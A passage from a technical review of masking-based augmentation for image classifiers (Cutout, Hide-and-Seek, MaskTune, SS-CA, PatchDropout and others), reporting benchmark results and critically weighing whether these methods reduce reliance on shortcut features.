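ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B.

They draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and make each side of the hole √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image. If λ is 0.6, for example, the hole is 63% as wide and as high as the image. If the first image shows a dog and the second shows a cat, the new label is then 60% dog and 40% cat.

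Over 300 epochs of training, CutMix lowered the error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%, while Cutout lowered it to 22.93%. *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (2021) reports a smaller gain, from 76.27% to 77.41% accuracy.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the mixed labels. On CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered the error from 16.45% to 14.47%, but only to 15.89% when the image with the larger share supplied the whole label. The area each image covers is a rough guide to the right label, since the pasted region may contain only background. *Survey* (Naveed, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes several later methods that adjust the label or choose the region to avoid this problem.

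### Better localisation as evidence

Singh and colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek mainly for locating objects with a network that has only seen class labels. They compute a class activation map (CAM) from the last feature maps F₁, …, F_M and the weights W(c, i) that connect them to class c:

CAM(c) = Σᵢ W(c, i) Fᵢ.

Because the network averages each feature map before the final linear layer, the class score is the average of this map over all positions, plus a constant. The map therefore shows how much each position contributes to the score. To get a bounding box, they keep the positions where the map is above a threshold (20% of its maximum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network) and draw a box around the largest connected group. A box counts as correct if its intersection with the true box is more than half of their union.

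Hide-and-Seek raised the share of correct boxes on ImageNet from 54.90% to 58.75% for AlexNet and from 58.41% to 60.29% for GoogLeNet. The standard AlexNet's maps often covered only an animal's face, while the maps from the AlexNet trained with Hide-and-Seek also covered parts of the body. Raising the probability of hiding a cell from 0.33 to 0.75 left the share of correct boxes at about 58% but hurt classification, so the share of images with both the right class and a correct box fell from 38.05% to 34.21%.

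A wider map is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses more of the object, because the gains mostly disappeared in a later comparison. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) tested six methods under one protocol. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the average scores over three datasets as 61.2 for plain CAM, 60.2 for Hide-and-Seek and 60.9 for CutMix. On ImageNet alone, the scores were 62.4, 62.6 and 62.2. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) cites this comparison for the claim that no later method differs significantly from CAM. The threshold for cutting the map may explain part of the change, since it heavily affects the size of the box.

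Even a real improvement would leave two gaps in the argument. First, each position in the last feature map summarises a large area of the image, so a spread-out map doesn't show exactly which pixels the network used. Second, the additional evidence may not belong to the object, in which case a network that relied on a local shortcut would have replaced it with a wider one. In one of Singh and colleagues' failure cases, the map for "fence" spreads to the house behind it. Houses often appear with fences, so when the mask hides parts of the fence, the network can learn to use the house instead. They saw the same thing in videos of diving, where the network came to rely on the swimming pool.

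Testing on partly occluded images measures reliance on small regions more directly. On 200 such photographs, AlexNet trained with Hide-and-Seek was 3% more accurate, a difference of about six images, which could easily be chance. The gain on ordinary photographs is better established, at least for large networks. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.15% to 77.20% with Hide-and-Seek after 160 epochs of training.

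### Joint training on ImageNet

Cutout helped on small datasets, but Ghiasi and colleagues found no gain on ImageNet. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, argue that this was because of how researchers mixed masked and intact images. They propose joint training, in which they copy each batch of 256 images, mask the images in one copy with the mean colour, and train on all 512 together. The two versions of an image have the same crop and orientation, so they differ only where one is masked.

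Joint training doubles the number of images the network processes. To separate the effect of this doubling from the effect of masking, Fong and Vedaldi also trained on duplicated batches with nothing hidden. They trained four networks for 100 epochs each, using Hide-and-Seek with a 4 by 4 grid and keep rates from 0.5 to 0.9. They also tried covering one salient square 56 pixels wide.

| Network | Standard training | Duplicated, nothing hidden | Hide-and-Seek (best keep rate) | One salient square (best layer) |
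|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.40 | 76.40 | 77.02 (0.5) | 76.57 |
| VGG16-BN | 74.11 | 74.95 | 75.02 (0.5) | 75.06 |
| VGG16 | 71.75 | 72.37 | 72.41 (0.6) | 72.48 |
| AlexNet | 56.39 | 57.34 | 57.36 (0.9) | 57.42 |

*ImageNet accuracy in per cent, from Fong and Vedaldi. Averages of three runs, except for the salient square on ResNet-50 (one run).*

With Hide-and-Seek, only ResNet-50 gained clearly. The other networks gained at most 0.07 points over the duplicated baseline, less than the typical variation between runs (0.14). That baseline shows that nearly all of AlexNet's gain of almost a full point came from seeing each image twice, not from masking.

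Cutout with joint training did slightly better on ResNet-50. Fong and Vedaldi placed between one and eight squares on each image, with sides of 56, 84 or 112 pixels. The best setting, six squares of 84 pixels that together hide about half of the image, reached 77.25%. This figure is probably a little optimistic because it comes from a single run and is the best of 15 settings. However, 14 of the 15 settings beat the baseline and their average was 76.87%, so a gain of about half a point seems real. On AlexNet, only one of the 15 settings beat the baseline, and eight squares of 112 pixels lowered accuracy to 54.95%.

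Fong and Vedaldi conclude that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from occlusion. If so, capacity can't just mean the number of weights, since VGG16 has about five times as many as ResNet-50. They also suggest using the best keep rate to measure how much occlusion an architecture can handle. But VGG16-BN did best at the same keep rate as ResNet-50 and gained almost nothing from occlusion.

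These are all measurements of clean accuracy, which can rise without any change in how much the network depends on a small region. Fong and Vedaldi also show saliency maps that cover more of the object after masked training. They chose these examples from images that the masked-trained network classified correctly and the standard one did not, so the examples may not be typical. In one of them, the masked-trained network recognises a suit mainly from the tie, which is itself a small region.

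### Whether the intact copy is necessary

To find out whether the intact copy matters, Fong and Vedaldi trained ResNet-50 on only one copy of each image, which was left intact with some probability and masked otherwise. Accuracy was mostly below the baseline, even when half of the images were intact. Training only on masked images and then fine-tuning on full ones didn't help either. They conclude that the network has to see both versions in the same batch.

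Other results make this doubtful. Singh and colleagues gained about a point by leaving half of the images intact, without any duplication, and Yun and colleagues gained 0.75 points with plain Cutout. Both groups trained for longer, for 160 and 300 epochs respectively, which could explain the difference. Training for 100 epochs with half of the images masked uses each image intact about 50 times, while joint training uses it 100 times intact and 100 times masked. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because Ghiasi and colleagues trained for 270 epochs and still gained nothing from Cutout.

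ResNet-50 can train well without ever seeing an intact image. In batch augmentation, each batch contains several copies of an image, each with its own random crop, so the copies differ even without masks. With four copies of each image, ResNet-50 reached 77.71% accuracy without masks, 77.75% with Cutout on every copy, and 77.82% with Cutout on half of them. Even with every copy masked, accuracy was well above standard training, but masking added at most about 0.1 points.

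The gains from Cutout and Hide-and-Seek come from experiments between 2017 and 2019, mostly with little augmentation beyond cropping and flipping. They may not carry over to a training recipe that already varies the images heavily, where masking may add little clean accuracy but could still reduce reliance on a shortcut.

### Salient and random squares compared

To choose the salient square, Fong and Vedaldi compute a saliency map at one layer of the network. At each position, they multiply the length of the activation vector by the length of its gradient vector. They then enlarge the map to the image's size, find the 56-pixel square with the highest total saliency, shift it at random by up to 16 pixels, and cover the part of the image inside it.

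This square hides only 6% of the image. With it, VGG16-BN reached 75.06% accuracy, about the same as with half of the image hidden at random (75.02%). Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that the mask can be much smaller when it covers the important parts. This is plausible, but both results are barely above the duplicated baseline's 74.95%, so the two methods may have had equally little effect. Hiding 10% at random gave only 74.66%, which is slightly better evidence for their view.

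Salient masking did not match random masking on ResNet-50. The best of four layers reached 76.57%, and two layers fell below the baseline. Fong and Vedaldi think a single square hides too little for this network. That may explain the gap to the best random masks, but one randomly placed square of the same size reached 76.72%. Choosing the salient square therefore brought no visible advantage, though each figure comes from a single run, so they don't show that random placement is better.

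DeVries and Taylor first designed Cutout to cover the parts of each image where the network's features responded most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels. This worked well, but covering squares of fixed size at random positions worked just as well, so they chose the simpler method.

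## Hiding the regions the network relies on most

A random mask often covers regions that the network barely uses, and it rarely covers the whole of a small shortcut. Salient masking uses the network itself to choose the region, in a loop:

1. Compute a saliency map for a training image.
2. Mark every location whose saliency is above a threshold.
3. Hide the marked locations and keep the label.
4. Train the network on the result, then stop or go back to step 1.

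Fong and Vedaldi found that covering a salient square instead of a random one did not improve clean accuracy on ImageNet. But clean accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on shortcuts, and a correct saliency map would hide a corner watermark that the network relies on nearly every time. The case for salient masking therefore depends on whether the map is correct. Methods differ in whether they recompute the map as the network changes.

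### Masks that change during training

In *See Better Before Looking Closer* (2019), Hu, Qi and colleagues draw new masks throughout training. They built the WS-DAN network to distinguish similar classes, such as bird species. A small trained layer turns the network's feature maps into M attention maps A₁, …, A_M (M = 32 in the best version), each meant to respond to one part of the object, such as a bird's head. These maps are unrelated to the attention weights of a transformer. The network multiplies its feature maps by each attention map, averages each product over all positions, and classifies the image from the M resulting vectors. An extra loss term pulls each map's vector toward its running average, which encourages the map to respond to the same part across images.

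Attention dropping picks one of these maps at random for each training image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

A*ₖ(i, j) = (Aₖ(i, j) − min Aₖ) / (max Aₖ − min Aₖ).

Attention dropping then hides every location where A*ₖ(i, j) > 0.5, and the network trains on both the intact and the masked image. Since the largest value of A*ₖ is always 1, the mask always hides something, but nothing limits its size. Hu and colleagues warn that a random square may erase the whole object, and attention dropping could do the same if the chosen map covers the object evenly.

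On CUB-200-2011, a benchmark of 200 bird species, accuracy was 86.4% without dropping, 86.7% with random squares and 87.4% with attention dropping. The advantage of attention dropping over random squares is uncertain, because it amounts to about 40 of the 5,794 test photographs and Hu and colleagues give only one figure for each method. The overlap between the predicted and the true box around the bird rose much more, from 38.4% without dropping to 45.8% with random squares and 59.1% with attention dropping. However, the predicted box comes from the attention maps, so the overlap is only indirect evidence about what the classifier uses.

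Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, hide features instead of pixels. Their method, Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), works on the last feature maps of a convolutional network. In an 18-layer ResNet these form a 7 by 7 grid with 512 values in each cell. The basic version has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every value in the grid, and average it over the 512 values in each cell.
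2. Set all values to zero in the third of the cells with the highest averages, about 16 of the 49.
3. Compute the loss from the remaining features and update the whole network.

The final version of RSC also mutes whole channels in some images. It leaves two thirds of each batch unchanged, partly because the network has to learn basic cues from complete features at the start of training.

Huang and colleagues tested RSC on PACS, which has seven classes of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained the network on three styles and tested it on the fourth. RSC raised average accuracy from 79.94% to 85.15%. Muting random features gave 81.22%, and muting the most active features gave 82.91%, so choosing which features to mute by their gradient seems to help. The largest gain was on sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.59% to 80.85%. On photographs it fell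 from 96.28% to 95.99%.

The results are probably a little optimistic because Huang and colleagues used accuracy on the test styles to choose what share of cells to mute. But every share they tried, from 13.7% to 66.7%, beat the baseline by at least two points. On ImageNet, RSC raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.18%. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because they fine-tuned for 80 epochs and took the baselines from published models.

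They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the gap between the loss with and without the muted features shrinks at each training step. In their experiment on PACS, the gap did shrink after the first epoch. The shrinking gap shows that the network comes to depend less on the muted features, but not that the features it uses instead will work on other data.

RSC has two weaknesses as a way to remove a local shortcut. First, a cell can have a large gradient but values close to zero, in which case muting it changes almost nothing. Second, a watermark in a muted cell may still affect the cells around it. Masking the pixels instead would prevent this.

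### Masks made once from a finished network

MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki et al.) runs the loop only once. It starts with a network that has finished standard training and makes one masked copy of each training image.

1. Run the network on the image and take the class with the highest score, whether or not it is correct.
2. Compute a saliency map A for this class with xGradCAM, which uses gradients to combine the feature maps of a chosen layer into one coarse map.
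3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in the map.
4. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and set the pixels to zero wherever A(i, j) > μ + 2σ.
5. Fine-tune the network on the masked images for one epoch at a low learning rate, such as the last rate used in standard training.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use the predicted class in step 1 to hide whatever the network relied on, even when its prediction was wrong. They keep the fine-tuning short because more epochs or a higher learning rate made the network forget useful features.

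They also tried thresholds of μ, μ + σ and μ + 3σ, and found that μ + 2σ generally worked best. The two lower thresholds removed a large portion of the image, and the highest removed very little. By a standard inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the values in any map can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean, so the mask can hide at most half of the map at μ + σ, a fifth at μ + 2σ and a tenth at μ + 3σ.

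This limit protects most of the image, but it also means that the mask can miss a wide cue completely. Take a map with the value 1 over a share s of the image and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is s and its standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), so the mask hides the bright region only if

1 > s + 2√(s(1 − s)),

which is true only when s is below 0.2. If the network relied evenly on a background that fills half of the image, MaskTune would hide nothing. Real maps usually have peaks, in which case the mask would hide the peaks and leave the rest of the background visible. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues themselves name one shortcut that the method may not handle, a slight change to all pixel values by a camera or medical scanner.

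### What the complexity proposition proves

The theoretical argument for MaskTune is a short proposition about complexity. Let C measure how complex a network is, and suppose that training always returns the least complex network with zero training loss. If the networks before and after fine-tuning both fit the original training data, then

C(final) ≥ C(initial).

The proof is that training could have returned the final network but returned the initial one, so the initial one can't be more complex.

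This is a weak result, because the inequality follows directly from the assumption about training. It would hold for any other network that fits the data, including one that had memorised every image. It would also hold, with equality, if fine-tuning changed nothing. The proof doesn't refer to the cues the final network uses, so it doesn't show that the network has learned better ones, and the support for MaskTune has to come from experiments.

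### Results with planted and natural shortcuts

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first planted a shortcut in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to separate low digits (0–4) from high digits (5–9). In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high digits had a small blue square in the top left corner. In the test, every high digit had the square and no low digit did. MaskTune scored 98.3% on this test, while training with randomly placed masks scored 59.1%. On digits without any squares, MaskTune scored 98.5% and random masking scored 91.0%.

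This is better than the two-cue toy example would suggest. In that example, fine-tuning only on masked copies failed whenever the shortcut was reversed. The results probably differ because a real network uses shared weights to process the square and the digits.

The test also favored MaskTune in two ways. MaskTune fills masked regions with zero, which matches the black background of MNIST digits, so hiding the square probably left an ordinary digit with no visible hole, whereas a hole would remain visible in a photograph. Random masking was also a weak baseline for this shortcut, because a randomly placed window seldom covers a corner.

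CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, contains a natural shortcut for telling blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%) show blond men, so a network can do well by treating men as dark-haired. Researchers measure reliance on this shortcut with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which here is blond men. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0% without using information about the subgroups. The best earlier method without that information reached 55.0%.

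Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. Blond men are so rare that a 31-point gain among them adds only about 0.3 points to the average, so the other groups must have lost more than four points on average. Joint training in the toy example similarly lost accuracy on images where the shortcut works.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. The task is to separate waterbirds from land birds, and about 95% of the training images have a matching background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some backgrounds already contained other birds, and removed those images. They also found that some land birds were labeled "waterbird", and corrected the labels.

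On the corrected dataset, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%, while average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. Group DRO, which uses the subgroup labels in training, reached 89.3%. These scores can't be compared with results on the original dataset, where standard training had a worst-group accuracy of about 60%. Correcting the dataset alone raised this baseline by about 21 points, nearly four times MaskTune's gain.

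*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also corrects this error, which it traces to three species of land bird mislabelled as waterbirds. The error affects the baseline because a land bird on a land background, if labelled "waterbird", counts as a waterbird on land, which is one of the two rare groups. A network that correctly recognises the bird is then marked wrong.

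Another test, the Background Challenge, uses nine broad ImageNet classes and replaces or removes the background.

| Test images | Standard training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Background from another image of the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Background from an image of a random class | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Object only, no background | 85.6 | 88.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the Background Challenge, from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues.*

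The standard network loses 14.2 points when a background from the same class is replaced with a random one, and the MaskTune network loses 12.5. The MaskTune network still depends heavily on the background, as one might expect when the mask can hide only a fifth of the map.

On the full ImageNet benchmark, accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that some classes improved greatly, such as "projectile, missile" (25% to 80%) and "crane" (44% to 82%). Since the average fell, other classes must have become worse. ImageNet has a separate "missile" class with very similar photographs, so part of the gain on "projectile, missile" may come from the network switching its answers from one label to the other.

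MaskTune can also help a classifier abstain when its prediction is uncertain. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues keep both the initial and the fine-tuned network, multiply their probabilities for each class, and give an answer only if the product is high enough. For linear models, they prove that the two models' predictions agree on a new image exactly when the masked feature has the same relation to the other features as in training. For example, if cows always stood on grass in the training images, the predictions would disagree on a cow on sand.

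With 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images rejected, the error was 6.54%, compared with 6.98% for the best competing method. With 10% rejected, it was 4.74%, slightly above that method's 4.67%. The comparison doesn't include a pair of ordinary networks, so some of the benefit may come from combining two predictions.

### Several shortcuts in the same image

A single round of masking can fail when an image contains more than one shortcut, because the network may switch to another one. To test this, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added two coloured squares to the MNIST digit images and ran MaskTune for up to three rounds. In one version they combined each new mask with the earlier ones, and in the other they applied only the new mask to the original image.

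| Rounds | Masks added up, reversed test | Masks added up, original digits | New mask only, reversed test | New mask only, original digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 59.9 | 28.1 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 24.9 | 58.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent with two planted shortcuts, from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. The two versions are identical in round 1, so the differences there are variation between runs.*

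Keeping the earlier masks when adding a new one solved the problem in the second round, but replacing them never did. This is probably because the second mask covers the second square but uncovers the first, which the network can still use. Methods that draw new masks during training may have the same problem because they also discard the old ones. But they alternate between masks many times, so a network might eventually learn to do without either shortcut.

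*Pan-FM* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model pre-trained on medical data covering several organs. Under random masking, the model's attention moved from one dominant organ to another. The paper's remedy is to mask organs more often when they receive more attention. This reduced fatty tissue's share of attention to 32%, four percentage points lower than with random masking, and increased the share on small organs. But attention also guides the masks, so this is weak evidence that the model's predictions depend on more organs.

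In practice, nobody knows how many shortcuts a dataset contains or how many rounds of masking it needs. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training images, reasoning that no useful features are left. But a large network could memorise those images, and then training accuracy would stay high even after the object was completely masked.

### When the mask removes the object

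MaskTune assumes that the network doesn't need the most salient region to classify an image. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) disputes this assumption and calls it the method's most noticeable weakness. A network given standard training doesn't always focus on a shortcut. If the map highlights the bird in a Waterbirds image, the mask hides the bird and leaves a lake labeled "waterbird". Fine-tuning on such images teaches the network to use the background, which the method is meant to prevent.

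The study closest to an independent replication supports this concern. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran MaskTune as one of several baselines for their own method. They chose its threshold by average accuracy on a validation set that contained the same shortcut as the training set, since a user who doesn't know the shortcut would have no better way to choose it. They also report how much higher the worst-group accuracy would have been with the best threshold.

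| Dataset | Standard training | MaskTune, chosen by average accuracy | MaskTune, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.9 | 35.7 | about 54 |
| CelebA (15% of the training images) | 34.8 | 37.0 | about 40 |
| BAR (actions in typical scenes) | 29.6 | 17.6 | about 42 |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 47.0 | 13.9 | about 27 |
| Coloured digits, even or odd | 56.0 | 72.8 | about 73 |

*Worst-group accuracy in per cent (worst-class accuracy for BAR), from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The last column multiplies the chosen model's accuracy by the ratio they report.*

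MaskTune did worse than standard training on three of the five tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that on BAR and the ten-class digits, the masks removed relevant features. In the digit task, the misleading colour covers the whole digit, so no mask can hide the colour without also hiding the shape. Even with the best threshold, MaskTune scored about 20 points below standard training on this task.

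On Waterbirds, the best threshold would have beaten standard training by about nine points in worst-group accuracy, but selecting the threshold by average accuracy led to a bad choice. The selected model had slightly higher average accuracy than the standard one (98.2% against 97.7%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (35.7%), as one would expect if the masks had hidden the birds and made the network rely more on the background. Mean worst-group accuracy over all the thresholds tried was 46.8%, so choosing one at random would have been better on average.

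The results don't directly contradict those of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who recommend a fixed threshold and used a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18). But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. On CelebA, even the best threshold gave only about 40%, far below the original 78.0%, and the smaller training set may be partly responsible. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that implementation and fine-tuning details can also substantially change the conclusions about worst-group accuracy in research on Feature Sieve, a method that suppresses simple features during training.

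MaskTune can also reduce accuracy when there is no shortcut to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 70.1% on the CUB bird photographs, which have no known shortcut. The loss on ImageNet was much smaller, at 0.65 points. Bird species often differ only in small details, so masking the most salient region may well remove the one detail that identifies the species.

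### Searching for regions that change the decision

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent method, Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA). It tries to get better masks by testing regions directly, searching for a small set whose removal would make the network choose a different class.

For an image x with the correct class y, the method first picks a rival class r at random from the wrong classes with the highest scores. It then divides the image into regions and builds up a set S, at each step adding the region that most increases

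F(S) = λ₁ p_r(x without S) + λ₂ (1 − p_y(x without S)) + λ₁ (1 − p_r(S alone)) + λ₂ p_y(S alone).

Here p_y and p_r are the network's probabilities for the correct class and the rival class, and λ₁ is four times λ₂ in the best setting. The first two terms are high if the network switches to the rival class when S is missing. The last two are high if S alone is enough for the network to recognise the correct class. The search stops when the prediction changes, or after 20 steps.

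SS-CA fills the chosen regions with a mixture of three softened versions of the image (50% low-frequency content, 25% blur and 25% mean colour) rather than leaving them blank. A filled image joins the originals in training only if the network still classifies it correctly and the correct class's lead over its strongest competitor has shrunk. The filled images have a weight of just 0.03 in the loss.

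The second check guards against false labels, since a network is unlikely to recognise an object that has disappeared. But it also discards the images most useful for reducing reliance on a shortcut. If a network recognises a carton only by its watermark, it will probably misclassify the image once the watermark is gone, and the check will exclude that image from training. The softened fill may also leave some shortcuts usable. Blurring may make a watermark unreadable, but a coloured square would keep much of its colour.

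Chen and colleagues tested SS-CA on ImageNet and two shifted versions of it. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, linear layer only | 71.44 → 77.14 | 31.63 → 49.67 | 33.94 → 38.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.01 → 81.49 | 37.05 → 40.76 | 25.07 → 26.74 |
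| ResNet-101 | 79.01 → 78.93 | 36.79 → 38.42 | 25.72 → 26.78 |

*Accuracy in per cent with standard training and with SS-CA, from Chen and colleagues.*

The largest gains are for CLIP, where training changed only a linear layer on top of a frozen network. SS-CA could therefore only change how this layer weighed the existing visual features, not teach the network new ones. It is surprising that images with a weight of 0.03 would add 18 points on ImageNet-R this way. This may be because the baseline was not fully trained, since a learning rate of one millionth is very low for a new linear layer. The two networks trained in full gained less, one to four points on the shifted images.

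Most of the improvement for CLIP also seems to come from the fill rather than the choice of region. The new search without the mixed fill gave 72.35% accuracy on ImageNet and 34.77% on ImageNet-R. Adding the fill raised these to 77.14% and 49.67%. The comparison does not include randomly chosen regions with the same fill, so it doesn't show how much the search contributes.

There is some evidence that a poor map of the regions a network relies on can lower accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the search raised CLIP's accuracy from 89.50% to 91.14%, but using a gradient-based map (Grad-CAM) to find the decision-changing regions lowered it to 89.14%. Chen and colleagues say the Grad-CAM regions are diffuse and often cover background. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes input gradients as often unstable or unfaithful explanations of vision transformers. *Masked Images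 Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which uses class activation maps to place its masks and fills the masked areas with patches from other images, barely improved on standard training in the same tests (71.54% on ImageNet with CLIP).

On corrupted images from the 100-class subset, SS-CA raised CLIP's accuracy by 4.0 points under noise, 3.4 under changes in brightness, 2.5 under changes in contrast and 2.1 under blur. Accuracy on clean images also rose by 3.2 points, so most of these gains probably come from the general improvement rather than a specific tolerance of corruption.

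The search has to run the network many times per image. To limit this computation, SS-CA makes new masks only at certain intervals, and training takes 1.54 times as long as usual (1.25 times with Grad-CAM). SS-CA also works less well on small images. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, Chen and colleagues show a case where the chosen regions are scattered and miss the main evidence, and they suggest adapting the number of search steps to each image. They didn't test SS-CA on images where a shortcut, such as a watermark, is missing or reversed, and an improvement on paintings and sketches doesn't show that a network has stopped relying on such a shortcut.

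## Dropping tokens in vision transformers

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so hiding a region from it means painting over that region. A vision transformer works on a list of tokens, and a shorter list is still a valid input. Liu, Matsoukas and colleagues (2022), in *PatchDropout*, use this to hide patches during training:

1. Cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a token, as usual.
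2. Add the position embeddings to all of the tokens.
3. Draw a random subset of the tokens and delete the others, but always keep the class token.
4. Pass the shortened list through the unchanged transformer and compute the ordinary loss.

At test time the transformer receives every token. In training, the position embeddings have to be added before any tokens are dropped. Otherwise the 98 tokens remaining from a 196-patch image would get positions 1 to 98, which would not match where the patches were in the image.

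A patch painted grey still produces a token that receives attention and can influence the output. Deleting the token removes the patch's contribution and avoids the need to choose a fill value. The network can still use the positions of the remaining tokens to infer which patches are missing.

Dropping tokens doesn't require rescaling either, because the attention weights sum to one over the tokens that remain. The balance between tokens does shift a little, though. If all attention scores were equal, the class token's attention weight on itself would be 1/197 with the full image and 1/99 with half the patches.

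### How much computation it saves

Liu and colleagues give the cost of a transformer with L layers, N tokens and d numbers per token as

2LN²d + 4LNd².

The first term comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, and the second comes from the linear maps that the model applies to each token separately.

For example, the Base model has L = 12 and d = 768, and a 224-pixel image gives N = 196. The first term is then 0.71 billion operations and the second is 5.55 billion, for a total of 6.26 billion. Dropping half of the tokens cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to a half, which leaves 2.95 billion operations, or 47% of the original total. An image 896 pixels wide has 3,136 tokens. The first term then accounts for two thirds of the total, and dropping half of the tokens leaves 33% of the operations.

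The measured computation falls less than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to steps the formula leaves out, such as cutting up the image and computing the class scores. But most of the gap probably comes from the small network in each layer that processes each token separately. This network usually has a hidden layer four times as wide as a token, which adds 8LNd² to the total.

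| Image width | Keep rate | Formula | Formula plus 8LNd² | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 0.5 | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| 224 | 0.25 | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| 896 | 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 896 | 0.25 | 12% | 17% | 18% |

*Cost of the Base model as a share of its cost with all tokens. The measurements are from Liu and colleagues.*

At the usual image size, the saving is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tokens dropped. This saving applies only during training, because the model uses all tokens afterwards.

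### Accuracy with fewer tokens

Liu and colleagues trained the Base model with a range of keep rates on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and CSAW (mammograms from which the model predicts the risk of breast cancer).

| Keep rate | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | CSAW (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.17 | 93.33 | 58.05 | 64.71 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
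| 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.38 | +0.29 |
| 0.3 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −1.21 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −3.04 | −1.23 | −2.19 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | −7.28 | −4.22 | −4.60 | −5.41 |

*Accuracy in per cent (AUC for CSAW) with all tokens, and the change in points at lower keep rates, from Liu and colleagues. Averages of three runs.*

With half of the tokens, results on all four datasets are within 0.4 points of the results with all tokens. With a tenth of them, about 20 patches per image, ImageNet accuracy is still 75.9%.

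Varying the keep rate works slightly better than fixing it. When Liu and colleagues drew a new keep rate between 0.5 and 1 at each training step, accuracy rose to 83.32% on ImageNet and 93.57% on CIFAR-100, and the AUC on CSAW rose to 65.04%. The gains are small, at 0.15 to 0.33 points, but consistent across the three datasets, and training still takes about a quarter less compute.

Dropping tokens also frees computation for larger images or a larger model. Training on 128-pixel images with a quarter of the tokens takes about as much computation as training on whole 64-pixel images, but raises ImageNet accuracy from 66.78% to 76.25%. The gain shrinks as the amount of computation grows. Training on 448-pixel images with a quarter of the tokens takes as much computation as training on whole 224-pixel images, but reaches 83.26%, only 0.09 points more. Using a larger network helps more for the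 same computation, reaching 83.81% with a quarter of the tokens.

On 896-pixel mammograms, keeping a quarter of the tokens gave an AUC of 66.63%, compared with 66.47% for keeping all of them, and took less than a fifth of the computation. Token dropping may suit this task unusually well, because much of a mammogram is empty air and because Liu and colleagues left out scans taken shortly before a diagnosis, so that the model would estimate risk rather than find existing tumours. A model that has to find a small lesion could lose much more accuracy when the lesion's patches are dropped.

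All of these models had already been trained on intact images from ImageNet-21K, a larger set of labelled photographs, so tokens were dropped only during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also trained models on CSAW from random weights. The AUC was 59.32% with all tokens, 0.16 points higher with half of them and 0.90 points lower with a quarter. The pre-trained models had still improved slightly with a quarter of the tokens. Pre-training may also affect shortcuts, since a network could learn one from ImageNet-21K before any tokens are dropped.

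Liu and colleagues also removed random patches at test time. The models trained with token dropping were more accurate than the standard model at every keep rate tested, although vision transformers already tolerate missing patches fairly well. The comparison favours token dropping, because they tested each of these models at the keep rate it was trained with. The test also removed scattered patches, as in training, so it provides little evidence about accuracy when a whole region is missing.

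On CIFAR-100 with a keep rate of 0.25, the patch sampling method made little difference. But Liu and colleagues enlarged these images from 32 pixels wide to 224, so each 16-pixel patch covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. Neighbouring patches are therefore nearly identical, and the sampling method could matter more on high-resolution photographs.

The Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows, needs a regular grid of tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore draw random rows and columns in each window and keep the tokens where they cross. With half of the tokens, Swin lost about one point on ImageNet, more than the standard transformer did.

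### MaskSub

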